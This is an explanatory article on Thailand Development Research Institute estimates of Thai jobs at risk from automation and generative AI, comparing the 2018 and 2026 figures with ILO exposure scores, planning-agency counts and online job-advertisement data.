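# Thailand Development Research Institute studies of how automation and AI affect Thai jobs

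## TDRI, the Thai labour market and the 2018 estimate of jobs at risk

The Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI) is a public policy research institute in Bangkok. Since at least 2018, its researchers have estimated how many Thai workers hold jobs that machines could take over. The early estimates covered robots and software in general, and more recent ones cover generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code. The results usually reach the public as a single figure in the millions. These figures are easy to misread because some count people in occupations that a machine could technically fill, while others project how many jobs the economy would lose over several years in a pessimistic scenario.

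TDRI is a private non-profit foundation established in 1984. According to Think Asia's *Thailand Development Research Institute*, Canada's aid agency supplied most of its early money, and the institute has since turned to research commissioned by government departments, state agencies and international bodies such as the World Bank. On Think Tanks' *Think tank to watch 2025* names the government's planning board as founder and Somkiat Tangkitvanich as leader, and lists 152 staff, compared with an average of 61 for Thai think tanks. The president answers to a Council of Trustees and a Board of Directors, according to Kooperation international's *TDRI Thailand Entwicklungsforschungsinstitut*. TDRI publishes research reports and a quarterly review, holds an annual public conference, and in 2018 had a column in the Bangkok Post on alternate Wednesdays. Its early job figures come from the conference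 and the column, which give totals but very little of the calculation behind them.

Thailand has a labour force of about 40 million, according to The Nation's *NESDC says 8.7m Thai workers are exposed to GenAI’s impact on jobs*, a 2026 article about the National Economic and Social Development Council (NESDC), the planning agency. Unemployment was low in the first quarter of 2026, at 0.94% or about 390,000 people, according to HRM Asia's *Thailand floats automation tax as AI puts millions of jobs at risk*. University graduates have the highest unemployment rate, at 1.6%, compared with 0.9% for people who left after lower secondary school, according to figures Bangkok Bank (2026) published in September.

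Thailand's low unemployment rate is weaker evidence of job security than it seems. *Reorienting the Thai Economy to Prepare for the Age of Technological Disruptions* (TDRI, 2018) counted more than half of Thai workers as informal in 2018, meaning the social security scheme for employees did not cover them. People without unemployment insurance can seldom afford to stay unemployed for long. TDRI's researchers also expected technology to push formal employees into freelance and platform work. A laid-off bookkeeper who starts driving for a ride-hailing company counts as employed, so technology could displace many Thai workers before the unemployment rate rose.

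A clerk in a Bangkok trading company can illustrate the terms used here. Her occupation is "office clerk", the category under which a labour survey counts her. Her tasks are the separate things she does in a day, which are typing invoices into a spreadsheet, filing delivery notes, answering the telephone and calming a customer whose order is late. Exposure is the degree to which AI could technically do those tasks, so she can have high exposure even if her firm has never bought any AI. Displacement means she loses work because the firm has bought AI. Augmentation means she keeps her job and uses the software to process more orders. In 2018 TDRI used automation probability, which is the likelihood, from 0 to 100%, that machines can do her occupation as a whole.

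### The 8.3 million

Nuthasid Rukkiatwong and Kotchakorn Khwamchareon (2018) estimated in *How to succeed in the age of AI* that 8.3 million Thais worked in "high-risk occupations", those with an automation probability above 70%. The estimate appeared in the Bangkok Post on 8 August 2018. About 37 million people had work in Thailand at the time, according to official data in Khaosod English's *Machines Coming to Take Millions of Thai Jobs* (2017), so the estimate covered between a fifth and a quarter of workers.

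A little over half of the 8.3 million had a middle-school diploma or less. That figure was already a few months old by August. TDRI's summary of its 2018 conference had put the same group at "almost half", so the true share is presumably close to 50%. Another TDRI account of the conference lists their occupations as shop salespeople, clerks, drivers, machine operators and assembly workers, most of them also on low incomes.

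Rukkiatwong and Khwamchareon warned readers not to assume that a degree would protect them, and argued for subsidised retraining. Their column cited a German start-up's invoice-processing software and programs that reviewed contracts. These examples showed that software was available for accounting and legal work, but not that any accountant or lawyer had lost work to it.

A year earlier, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, had warned that up to 44% of Thai jobs were at risk, with 9.2 million in the ten most vulnerable occupations alone, Khaosod English reported. The 44% figure is about twice TDRI's share. The TDRI column does not mention the gap, and it has no table of occupations that would let readers work out the reason.

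### How the probabilities arise

TDRI took its reasoning from the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. In *The future of employment* (2016), they estimated the probability of computerisation for each of 702 occupations.

1. They started from a United States government database that describes what each occupation requires of the people in it.
2. With the help of machine-learning specialists they labelled 70 occupations by hand, each one either automatable or not, choosing cases where they felt sure of the answer.
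3. They picked out the ratings in the database that measure abilities machines lacked, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion.
4. They trained a statistical program, a Gaussian process classifier, on the 70 labelled cases. It learned how the chance of an "automatable" label changes as the ratings change, and it gives similar probabilities to occupations with similar ratings.
5. They ran the classifier over all 702 occupations and added up the employment in those that scored above 70%. For the United States this came to 47% of all jobs.

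Estimating a total for Thailand also requires matching the American occupations to Thai ones and counting the Thai workers in each. The column does not explain how TDRI did this. Any such matching assumes that a clerk in Thailand, for example, does roughly the same work as a clerk in the United States.

Under this procedure, "70%" is the classifier's confidence that an occupation belongs with those the experts called automatable. It does not mean that machines can do 70% of the tasks or that seven in ten workers will lose their jobs, and it is not tied to any date. TDRI itself makes a similar mistake in its conference summary, which cites Frey and Osborne for the claim that technology "will" replace half of workers in many countries, including Thailand. A few pages later, the summary gives the 8.3 million figure, which is less than a quarter of workers.

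The theory behind the classifier is in an earlier working-paper version, *The Future of Employment*. It writes output as Q = (S + C)¹⁻ᵝNᵝ, where S is labour in tasks that computers can do, C is computer capital, N is labour in tasks they cannot do, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of N. Because the formula adds S and C, firms can replace S with C, and they do so as computers get cheaper. N is multiplied instead, so more computer capital makes those workers more productive. Workers in the model respond by moving from S to N. The model does not include unemployment, which matters when headlines present estimates derived from it as lost jobs.

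What belongs in N depends on three abilities that Frey and Osborne thought hard to automate:

- **Handling objects in disordered places.** Robots could recognise simple shapes but struggled to pick out objects in clutter, to grip irregular ones, and to notice and recover when they dropped something.
- **Creativity.** Producing novelty was easy enough, and programs already composed music and drew pictures. The obstacle was stating what makes a new thing valuable clearly enough to put it into code.
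- **Social skill.** Negotiation, persuasion and care all depend on it.

Rukkiatwong and Khwamchareon illustrated the theory with three occupations, including data entry and psychiatry. Data entry requires none of the three abilities, because the material arrives in a regular form and the clerk does not have to invent anything or persuade anyone. TDRI put its probability of disappearing above 99%. Psychiatry is at the low-risk end because nearly all of the work depends on the relationship with a patient, and in the column's version of the theory, a high requirement for even one of the abilities is enough to protect a job.

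Low-paid work is not always at high risk of automation. Housekeeping needs little schooling and pays badly, yet the column counts it among the tasks AI cannot do, because things in a home are not arranged in any particular pattern. This protection depends on the surroundings as much as on the task, so an employer who can make the surroundings more orderly can automate work that a robot could not do in a home kitchen. The Oxford working paper notes that warehouses, hospitals and supermarkets have layouts that suit wheeled machines, and that a warehouse robotics company got around the problem of navigation by sticking bar codes on the floor.

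All of this reflects what well-informed people believed in the 2010s. Frey and Osborne thought it unlikely that machines would take over highly creative occupations "in the next decades", but generative AI has since made that judgement out of date. The Nation reports that by 2026 the planning agency said managers were handing document summaries and in-depth analysis to AI, while it still regarded communication and interpersonal skills as hard to replace. Social skills have held up better than creativity, so a list of safe occupations drawn up in 2018 needs redoing.

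### The objection from tasks

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) had already published the main criticism of the method when TDRI used it. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, they objected to treating an occupation as a single unit that is either automated or not. They argued that even workers in occupations labelled high-risk often spend much of their time on things machines cannot easily do. A clerk in Bangkok, for example, might spend part of her day on invoices and part on angry customers, and software that reads invoices would automate only the first part. Tasks can also differ between clerks with the same job title, some of whom may never handle an invoice.

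They therefore estimated automatability from the tasks that individual workers do, allowing for differences within each occupation. Across 21 mostly rich countries, they found that an average of 9% of jobs were automatable, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. Frey and Osborne had already conceded part of the point, writing that computerising some tasks would simply free people's time for others.

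Thailand was not among the 21 countries, and Thai workplaces divide up tasks differently, so nobody can scale 8.3 million down by the same ratio. Still, the objection means that 8.3 million was probably too high a count of the whole jobs machines could do in 2018. It is less reassuring about the present, because the 9% rests on a 2016 view of which tasks are hard for machines, and fewer tasks are hard for them now.

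### Three million jobs in twenty years

TDRI's president, Somkiat, gave the other 2018 figure at the annual conference in May, when he warned that Thailand could lose as many as three million jobs over 20 years if it failed to adapt to digital technology. The Nation reported the speech in an article that TDRI republished. The figure is part of a set of three growth scenarios described in the conference summary.

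| Scenario | Average growth per year | Income per head in 2036 | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand does not respond adequately | 2.1% | about $8,600 | about 3.1 million |
| The government carries out its "Thailand 4.0" plan | 3.1% | about $10,300 | about 1.5 million |
| Thailand 4.0 plus an AI strategy and new craft, creative and care jobs | 4.3% | about $12,500 | no figure given |

Thailand 4.0 was the government's programme of investment incentives, infrastructure and industrial robots. Even TDRI's best case fell short of the official target of 5% growth. The projections depend on strong assumptions about how far policy would succeed. Somkiat expected the government to achieve half of its aims for industry and a quarter of those for farming and services.

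In the worst case, Thailand loses jobs because it automates too little, whereas the 8.3 million are jobs at risk from automation. According to TDRI's account of the conference, a Thailand with too few robots would have higher production costs than its competitors, so factories would leave and take the jobs with them. Somkiat expected foreign competitors to take a fifth of the value added in manufacturing, and companies such as Facebook and Google to take 80% of the value added in local media. A seamstress could lose her job because her employer had closed, even if no machine in Thailand could do her work. In the second scenario, Thailand installs more robots and loses half as many jobs.

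The 8.3 million figure is a count of people in certain occupations at one date, not a forecast. The three million figure is a forecast of job losses over two decades if policy fails, and neither figure is part of the other. Press coverage such as The ASEAN Post's *Disruptive technology could cost Thai jobs* put them side by side, so a reader could easily mistake three million for the number of those 8.3 million jobs that will be lost.

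### Robots in factories

Searches turned up no dedicated TDRI study of how industrial robots affect factory employment, although the scenarios rely heavily on these robots. The conference summary does give company examples. The retailer Siam Global House and the manufacturer Khon Kaen Fishing Net had introduced automation, with "dramatic reductions" in their need for labour. The car-parts maker Denso simplified its production process before automating it and recovered the cost within a year. The summary gives no headcounts from before and after automation, and firms that had automated successfully are a poor guide to other firms.

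Other institutions studied the effects of automation more closely. *Technological Advancement, Import Penetration, and Labour Markets*, a study of Thai manufacturing, measured advanced technology by robot intensity, information technology and e-commerce. It found that technology had pushed few workers out of the job market and had mostly shifted them between skilled and unskilled work. The Bank of Thailand published research on industrial robots in March 2018. According to Prachatai English, the bank's view was that automation might have no immediate severe effect on industrial labour overall. The same article cites official figures for 2016, when 41 companies laid off 2,778 workers, up 68.9% on the year before. The figures attribute most of these layoffs to "technological change and downsizing", a category too broad to isolate the effect of robots, and the total is a tiny share of a workforce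 of 37 million.

### Adding trade to the method

TDRI had made separate estimates for machines replacing workers and for production moving abroad. Warn Lekfuangfu and Voraprapa Nakavachara, two economists at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, put both into one model. *The roles of trade and technology on future prospects* (2019), their report to a state research fund, distinguishes two ways work can leave Thailand, reshoring and relocation. In reshoring, automation makes production so cheap in rich countries that multinationals take it home. In relocation, Thai wages rise until companies prefer Vietnam or Cambodia.

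They kept Frey and Osborne's machine-learning approach, adapted the occupation codes to Thailand, and added earlier researchers' measures of which kinds of work can move across borders. They then calculated each occupation's combined risk of joblessness from technology and trade, and applied it to the number of workers in the occupation and the hours those workers worked.

Lekfuangfu and Nakavachara (2020), in *Reshaping Thailand's Labor Market Structure*, estimated that 12.14 million jobs were at risk in the worst case, about a third of the total and more than TDRI had estimated. The journal version, *Reshaping Thailand's labor market* (2021), which also draws on the opinions of local experts, raised the share to more than half. The difference between the two versions shows how much these estimates depend on the modeller's choices.

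The ranking of occupations is probably more useful than the total. Clerical jobs carried the highest risk, which agrees with TDRI's data-entry example. But the largest numbers of threatened jobs were in farming and services, where the risk was moderate, because most Thais work there.

Neither total accounts for how workers and businesses might adjust. The 2019 report says its authors could not reliably forecast which new occupations would appear or how workers would move between industries. The 2020 paper adds that some operations based abroad might return to Thailand.

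## The 2026 estimate of workers exposed to generative AI

TDRI based its 2026 estimate on tasks instead of the whole occupations it used in 2018. Puttipan Hiranyatrakul (พุทธิพันธุ์ หิรัณยตระกูล), a TDRI researcher, presented the figures at the institute's annual public conference in October 2026. According to the Thai business news site Bangkokbiznews (2026), Hiranyatrakul identified more than 50 occupation groups in which AI could take over a large part of the work. About 2.2 million Thais, or 5.6% of the workforce, work in these groups. Within the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), only Singapore and the Philippines have a higher share.

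These numbers come from journalists' reports of the talk, not from a TDRI paper. The conference was about insecurity in Thai people's lives, and Thai PBS Policy Watch's *เตือนรับ 4 ความเสี่ยงใหญ่ เขย่าความมั่นคงคนไทย* (2026) lists AI as one of its four big threats, along with geopolitical conflict, climate change and ageing. That theme helps explain why the talk focused on AI replacing workers.

Hiranyatrakul divided the occupations into two risk levels. In the "High Risk" group, which includes office clerks and data-entry staff, AI can do most of the small tasks that make up the job. The "Elevated Risk" group includes accountants, translators, marketers and creative workers, such as those in advertising, where AI can now produce the sound and pictures and do the editing. Bangkokbiznews uses stronger labels in Thai, "very high risk" and "high risk", so a Thai reader may think that accountants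 are in the top group.

The same news stories also report an unemployment figure of 3.66%, which comes from a separate simulation. The 2.2 million are people who now hold certain jobs, and TDRI has not predicted that all of them will lose those jobs.

### How the index turns tasks into people

TDRI took its classification from the ILO index, presumably the edition that the ILO and Poland's National Research Institute published in May 2025. The method has four stages.

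The first is to score tasks. The researchers began with nearly 30,000 descriptions of real work and combined worker surveys, expert reviews and AI models, according to UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025). Harrington's *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs* reports more than 50,000 human assessments. A panel of international experts then discussed the results over several rounds. The researchers used all this to build an AI assistant that predicts scores for the tasks in the international classification of occupations, as a summary by Aix-Marseille Université explains. Many of the scores are therefore a program's predictions, based on human judgements. A score close to 1 means generative AI could do the task, and a score close to 0 means it could do almost none of it.

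Each occupation's score is then the simple average of its tasks' scores, so a task that takes ten minutes a week counts as much as one that fills every morning. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), which reuses the ILO scores, counts 3,265 tasks in 427 occupations, or between seven and eight per occupation.

The third stage measures how widely the task scores spread around the average. If half of an occupation's tasks score 0.9 and the other half 0.2, a person still has to do the low-scoring half, even though the average is the same as in an occupation where every task scores about 0.55. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Huang, 2025) gives cut-offs for a method adapted from the ILO's earlier 2023 index. An occupation has "automation potential" if its average is above 0.6 and the average minus one standard deviation is still above 0.5. It has "augmentation potential" if its average is below 0.4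 and the average plus one standard deviation is above 0.5, meaning that the job is mostly hard for AI but contains some tasks that AI does well.

A data-entry clerk and an accountant show how this works. The scores in the table are made up, and only the last row comes from the ILO.

| | Data-entry clerk | Accountant |
|---|---|---|
| First task | Type figures from paper forms: 0.80 | Prepare the yearly accounts: 0.80 |
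| Second task | Check entries against the originals: 0.70 | Reconcile bank statements: 0.80 |
| Third task | Update customer records: 0.75 | Advise an owner about a loan: 0.40 |
| Fourth task | Export the data as a report: 0.75 | Answer a tax inspector in person: 0.20 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| ILO category | High exposure | Significant exposure |

The clerk passes both of Huang's tests for automation, since 0.75 minus 0.04 is 0.71. The accountant fails the first, and would not fall into any named category because Huang leaves averages between 0.4 and 0.6 unclassified. The 2025 ILO index grades such cases. Its six levels are no exposure, minimal exposure, and four "gradients" from low (Gradient 1) to high (Gradient 4). According to an explainer on eTrade for all, AI can automate only some tasks in the lower three gradients, and the scores vary within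 each job.

Finally, a labour survey supplies the number of people in each occupation. The office clerk in the Bangkok trading company is counted in full among the 2.2 million, even though she spends part of her day calming customers. The index breaks occupations into tasks, which partly answers the objection that Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage raised against the older method, but it gives everyone with the same job title the same score, whether or not they do the same work.

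### Matching TDRI's groups to the ILO's levels

TDRI's "High Risk" and "Elevated Risk" groups are probably the ILO's Gradients 4 and 3. *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN*, a July 2026 ILO brief, puts general office clerks and data-entry clerks in Gradient 4, and accountants, financial advisers, software developers and economists in Gradient 3. TDRI splits its examples between its two groups in the same way.

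The group sizes are also consistent with TDRI's two groups matching Gradients 4 and 3. *Navigating Generative AI's transformations in ASEAN labour markets*, by Huynh and Weidenkaff of the ILO, reports that 3 to 4% of jobs in Thailand are in the highest category, Gradient 4, which leaves roughly 2% for TDRI's second group. Across ASEAN, Gradient 4 accounts for 3.3% of employment and Gradient 3 for 2.2%. Gradients 1 and 2 together account for more than 17%, far too much to fit within TDRI's total. Huynh and Weidenkaff associate an "elevated risk of job displacement" with the top category, whereas TDRI uses "elevated" for the one below it.

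Thailand's rank depends on which jobs are counted. On the ILO's broad measure, which adds up all four gradients, Thailand ranks eighth of nine ASEAN countries, with 20.6% of employment exposed. The share is 42.2% in Singapore, 28.1% in the Philippines, 21.7% in Indonesia and 20.8% in Viet Nam. TDRI's third-place ranking can still be correct because it refers to a narrower group of jobs. Viet Nam, for instance, has almost the same broad exposure as Thailand, but less than 2% of its jobs are in the top category.

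Neither rank is very reliable. In an earlier ILO comparison, reported in BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026), Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam were all between 21% and 22%, so small differences in the data can change their order. The ILO also lacks the survey records needed to score Malaysia, so if TDRI used the ILO's figures to rank countries, it left out a large neighbour that could well rank above Thailand.

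### The planning agency's count

Five months before the TDRI conference, the NESDC published its own estimate, based on the same line of ILO research. The agency applied the ILO scores to the Labour Force Survey for the last quarter of 2025 and found 8.7 million workers, or 21.8% of the labour force, in jobs that generative AI is likely to affect. The Nation reports the agency's breakdown of these workers.

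| | At risk of replacement | Likely augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 2.2 million (5.4%) | 6.5 million (16.3%) |
| Average monthly income | 27,820 baht | 21,506 baht |
| With a bachelor's degree or more | 55.8% | 27.3% |
| Average age | 36.5 | 42.3 |
| In and around Bangkok | 53.0% | 37.3% |

The replacement group is almost exactly the size of TDRI's total and contains the same sorts of jobs, so the two institutions very likely counted the same people. Their agreement is weak confirmation because both counts would be wrong if the ILO scores were wrong for Thailand.

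Besides the 2.2 million, the NESDC expects AI to augment the work of another 6.5 million people, about three-quarters of all the workers it expects AI to affect. Press reports of Hiranyatrakul's talk give no TDRI figure for augmentation. The largest occupations in this group are sales staff, shop owners and drivers. The NESDC expects sales staff to use AI to recommend products and manage stock while still negotiating with customers themselves, and drivers to use it for help with routes. These uses are plausible, but the label "augmentation" describes what the technology can do in a job, and a shop owner with better stock software may still decide to employ fewer assistants.

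The breakdown can also be used to check TDRI's claim about who is most at risk. Hiranyatrakul warned that AI would first replace well-paid "head jobs", or thinking work, that offer good prospects of promotion. According to the Thai news site Spring News (2026), TDRI contrasted these jobs with repair trades, wellness work and elderly care, which are still hard for AI to replace but do not pay very well.

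Workers at risk of replacement earn 29% more on average than those in the augmentation group, and they are twice as likely to have a degree. But about 1.9 million of the 2.2 million workers at risk have what the NESDC calls medium skills. Roughly a million are secretaries and other office support staff, including 750,000 clerks. Another half a million or so work in customer service, reception and public relations, including 310,000 in contact centres. Only 330,000 are high-skilled, mostly in marketing, finance and information technology. The typical exposed worker is a salaried office employee, quite often with a business degree, rather than an accountant or analyst.

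Thai women are around three to four times as likely as Thai men to work in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, according to an ILO brief, because so many of them do clerical work. Hourly earnings tend to rise with exposure in the five countries the brief compares, but the pattern is less clear in Thailand, especially between Gradients 2 and 3.

An exposure score doesn't show when AI will affect a job, so any claim about which workers it will affect first needs separate evidence. Some comes from records of how people in ASEAN use Claude, a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic. Computing work accounts for the most use, followed by education. Office and administrative work accounts for relatively little, despite its high exposure. This suggests AI is reaching programmers before clerks. However, one company's chatbot is a poor sample of all AI use, and programmers who use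 it a lot may be keeping their jobs because of it.

### From 8.3 million to 2.2 million

TDRI's figures for 2018 (8.3 million) and 2026 (2.2 million) measure different things, so the lower number does not mean the risk has fallen. The 2018 figure covered robots and software of every kind, including machines that drive, lift and assemble, while the 2026 figure covers only generative AI. A welder, for example, could be at high risk from robots and have no exposure to generative AI.

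The thresholds differ too. In 2018, TDRI counted occupations with an automation probability above 70%. In 2026, it counted occupations whose task scores put them in one of the upper groups of the ILO index. One threshold cannot be converted into the other, and the result depends heavily on where the threshold is set. If TDRI had counted every occupation with some real exposure, as the NESDC did for its larger total, the headline figure could have been 8.7 million, and newspapers might have reported a slight increase since 2018.

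The lists of occupations show the change better than the totals do. TDRI's 2018 account named shop salespeople, clerks, drivers, machine operators and assembly workers. Of these, only clerks are in the new high-risk group. The NESDC now puts sales staff and drivers in the augmentation group, and factory workers are not among the main occupations it names in either group. Their absence doesn't mean they are safe from robots, because the new index wasn't designed to measure that risk.

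By contrast, TDRI now treats creative work as less protected than it did in 2018. In the theory behind the 2018 estimate, creativity was one of three abilities that protect a job, and TDRI's most optimistic scenario that year relied on new craft, creative and care jobs. TDRI now gives advertising workers as an example of people at risk. Of the three kinds of work in that scenario, it still names only care as hard to replace.

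### How far to trust the index

The ILO has warned against reading exposure scores as forecasts, because they measure only what is technically possible, in a brief summarised in Digital Watch's *ILO warns against treating AI exposure indicators as job-loss forecasts*. The scores leave out whether automation would save money, which matters in Thailand, where a clerk's wages may be lower than the cost of reorganising an office around new software. They also treat each occupation separately, although workers move between them. The NESDC expects some displaced office staff to take work below their qualifications, such as app-based driving. Existing drivers would then face more competition even though their own exposure score had not changed.

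Firms have been slow to adopt AI even in Singapore, where wages are high and exposure is the highest in ASEAN. In a government survey from early 2026, cited by the ILO, 71.5% of firms had not begun to adopt AI and only 3.8% had built it into their core business.

A second weakness is that the index, which was built from Polish data, uses the same task list for a clerk in Thailand as for a clerk in Poland. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), a study from India, compared the ILO scores with two indices built on American data across 130 occupation groups. It found rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.83, where 1 would mean identical order, so the ranking doesn't depend much on whether the data are Polish or American. But none of the three sources describes Thai or Indian workplaces, and TDRI's total depends on which occupations score above a cutoff as well as on their order.

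Huang looked at the effect of national income more directly, by asking a language model to score the same tasks for a high-, a middle- and a low-income country. The average score fell from 0.453 to 0.427 and then to 0.404. These gaps are small but systematic, and they are enough to move an occupation across a nearby cut-off. The scores come from only one model, and they bunch around 0.6, which Huang thinks may be a bias in the model. Taken at face value, they suggest that a single worldwide score overstates exposure in a middle-income country like Thailand. The ILO likewise notes in its brief that its method ignores differences in digital infrastructure, which may limit actual exposure.

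Ratings of individual tasks can also change considerably. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which re-estimates an index of American occupations, lists 535 tasks that an earlier benchmark rated as directly exposed but its own scoring rates as not exposed. They include a flight attendant announcing a delay and a phlebotomist explaining to a patient how blood collection works. A chatbot can produce the words in both cases, and the disagreement is over whether that amounts to doing the task.

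The index's age causes an error in the opposite direction, because the AI that Thai offices eventually adopt will be able to do more than the index assumed. The ILO's conclusion that "few jobs consist of tasks that are fully automatable" referred to the technology of May 2025, about 17 months before TDRI presented its count. The NESDC expects AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without supervision, to reduce jobs with fixed procedures quickly. It then expects AI to spread into robots and autonomous systems, which would bring factory and transport workers back onto the list of exposed workers. Thai offices may well adopt AI more slowly than the index implies, but nobody has worked out whether that error is larger than the one caused by the index's age.

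Employment records provide a check on exposure estimates without relying on scores of what AI can do in future. In its July 2026 brief, the ILO found no evidence so far of large-scale job losses from generative AI in ASEAN. Employment in occupations with at least low exposure rose from 66 million in 2017 to 74 million in 2022 and 80 million in 2025. Employment in the highest exposure category grew more slowly after 2022 but continued to rise. The ILO adds that these trends can't establish cause and effect. The region's service industries were expanding anyway, and AI could have held back some hiring without reducing total employment.

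The evidence for Thailand is more limited. The share of Thai workers in the highest-exposure occupations hardly changed overall, although it fell markedly among those aged 15 to 24. The Thai data stop at the end of 2024, before the ILO published the scores that TDRI used, so they don't cover how Thai employers have used the AI models released since.

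## What online job advertisements show

Exposure scores describe what AI could do in a job, while job advertisements come closer to showing what employers are doing, because they list the skills firms ask for when hiring. The advertisements are also more recent than the ILO's employment records for Thailand. TDRI has drawn three sets of results from them. One covers AI jobs in 2025, another compares April to December 2024 with the same months of 2025, and the newest compares the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. Most public information about these results comes from summaries by a government office, a bank and the press.

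### From an advertisement to a statistic

TDRI began building its database of online job advertisements in 2018, with money from an Education Ministry fund, to help schools and universities respond to employers' needs. In *Big data to keep Thai workers afloat*, TDRI researcher Theanvanichpant (2020) wrote that AI software sorted advertisements from 12 job websites by occupation, required education, field of study, industry and location. Theanvanichpant argued that one advantage over surveys is that advertisements reveal new occupations that survey designers may not know about. By the last quarter of 2024, TDRI was covering 23 websites and 221,339 positions, according to *ตลาดแรงงานไทย*, a labour market study by SCB EIC, Siam Commercial Bank's research centre.

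Suppose the Bangkok trading company advertises for a second office clerk on three websites, using an English job title on one and Thai titles on the others, and asks for experience with AI tools. The software has to recognise that the three advertisements are for one vacancy, that all the titles mean "office clerk", and that the request for AI experience counts as asking for an AI skill. Theanvanichpant does not explain how the software does this. TDRI's other publications do not appear to include its rules for removing duplicates or detecting AI skills, or a list of the websites.

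The rule for deciding which advertisements ask for AI skills matters most. Lightcast, an American company that analyses job advertisements, counts an advertisement as an AI job if it names at least one skill on the company's list of AI skills, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026). Lightcast updates the list every year, which keeps it current with new products, but some of the growth in AI jobs may then come from newly added terms. Nobody outside TDRI can tell whether its figures have the same problem.

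The number of openings TDRI counts also depends on how many websites it covers. It counted about 315,000 openings in the first seven months of 2019, or 45,000 a month. In the last nine months of 2024 it counted about 71,000 a month, but from roughly twice as many sites, so the increase may have little to do with hiring. Counts from two periods are comparable only if TDRI used the same sites in both, and readers can't tell from the published summaries whether it did.

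### AI jobs in 2025

The largest percentages come from TDRI's 2025 report on the AI labour market, as summarised in *AI Talent Crisis*, a page on the website of the government's digital economy office (BDE). AI-related jobs grew by 31% in a year. Among these, demand for AI and machine-learning engineers rose by 278%, and demand for data annotators, who prepare data for training AI, for instance by labelling pictures, rose by 586%. Foreign companies offered 76% of the annotation jobs.

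BDE does not give the number of advertisements behind these percentages. A rise of 586% could be from 10 advertisements to 69, or from 1,000 to 6,860. BDE concludes that Thailand is building the entire AI value chain, from complex models to data preparation. Growth rates alone do not support so strong a conclusion, and the foreign share suggests much of the annotation serves AI companies based elsewhere. The annotator figure does show that AI is creating some entry-level work in Thailand, although BDE classes it as low-skilled.

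The same page gives 37% as the share of Thai job postings that require "AI-related skills". That category includes digital literacy and data analytics as well as the direct use of AI, so an advertisement for a clerk with basic computer skills might qualify. The figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many Thai employers want people who can use AI. BDE does not clearly attribute it to TDRI either.

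### The weaker market of 2025

Bangkok Bank's *Graduate Employment Crisis* (2026) reports TDRI's second set of results. TDRI counted 642,216 job postings between April and December 2024 and 580,505 in the same months of 2025, a fall of 9.6%. Because the whole market shrank, the change in an occupation's share of postings is more informative than the change in its number of postings. The last column below shows the change in share, which is the occupation's ratio of 2025 to 2024 postings divided by the same ratio for the whole market. For graphic designers, it is 0.870 ÷ 0.904, or about 0.96.

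| | Change in number of advertisements | Change in share of all advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | −9.6% | |
| Graphic designers | −13.0% | about −4% |
| Software engineers | −5.3% | about +5% |
| Accountants | about +7% | about +18% |

Most of the 13% fall in job advertisements for graphic designers matches the general decline. AI tools such as image generators may explain the rest, as may smaller advertising budgets.

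The number of software engineering advertisements that listed AI skills rose by 94.6% while the total fell by 5.3%, so the number that didn't list them must have fallen by more than 5.3%. If 10% of the 2024 advertisements had listed AI skills, for example, the others would have fallen by about 16%. Bangkok Bank concludes that employers still wanted software engineers but increasingly wanted ones who could work with AI. That is reasonable, although some firms may have just added a line about AI to advertisements they would have posted anyway.

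Employers advertised for more accountants in a year when they advertised for fewer people overall, although Hiranyatrakul named accountants among the workers AI could replace and the ILO index places them in its second-highest exposure category. Bangkok Bank suggests that accounting still needs someone to verify the work, know the regulations and take professional responsibility. The increase is compatible with the index, since a firm could automate its bank reconciliations and still need an accountant to sign the accounts.

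Alternatively, more accountants may have resigned, leaving more posts to refill, or firms may have wanted senior accountants and fewer juniors. The figures also stop in December 2025, and AI has improved a lot since. But advertised demand for accountants had not fallen by then, despite their high exposure. TDRI's warning about the occupation would be stronger if TDRI addressed its own contrary evidence.

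### A fourfold rise in two years

Hiranyatrakul presented the newest comparison at the October 2026 conference. Bangkokbiznews reports that the total number of advertisements grew by 6% between the second quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while the number asking for AI skills grew fourfold. Demand for these skills had spread beyond information technology to clerical, finance and management work. Spring News, covering the same presentation, reports that the share of advertisements asking for AI skills rose 3.9-fold.

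These two figures are consistent. The number of AI advertisements is the total number of advertisements multiplied by the AI share, so if the total grows 1.06-fold and the share grows 3.9-fold, the number of AI advertisements grows about 4.1-fold (1.06 × 3.9).

Neither news report gives the shares themselves, so the fourfold rise could be from 0.5% to 2% or from 10% to 40%, and only the latter would affect most people looking for work. BDE's 37% can't be used as the missing figure, because employers were already asking for digital literacy in 2024 and demand for it is unlikely to have quadrupled since.

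The growth rate is plausible. A fourfold rise over two years is roughly a doubling each year, which is close to the 94.6% rise for software engineers with AI skills. Demand for AI skills is also growing elsewhere. PwC (2026) analysed more than a billion advertisements and found that jobs requiring specific AI skills grew by 69%, against 9% for the whole market.

The 6% rise in all advertisements is harder to reconcile with the 9.6% fall in 2025. If the second quarter of 2025 fell by as much as the nine-month total, advertisements must have grown by about 17% in the following year. Hiring may have recovered that strongly, or TDRI may have collected advertisements from more websites. Adding websites would inflate the total but affect the AI share less, so the 3.9-fold figure is more reliable than the 6% figure.

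An advertisement that asks for AI skills also doesn't show that the job uses them. An employer can easily add "able to use AI" to an advertisement for a clerk even if it has no AI software. Pay would be a better test. PwC puts the average wage premium for AI skills at 62%, which suggests that employers value some of these skills, but that average includes specialist engineers, so it is little guide to the pay of clerks in Bangkok.

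### New graduates and entry-level work

TDRI claims that AI has already made it harder for new graduates to find work. According to Bangkokbiznews's account of the talk, AI has replaced much entry-level work and is already clearly affecting first-time job seekers. Spring News reports more cautiously that AI can replace some types of entry-level work, so graduates face more competition and may have fewer chances. According to The Nation, the NESDC's May 2026 findings list reduced employment for new graduates as a future challenge.

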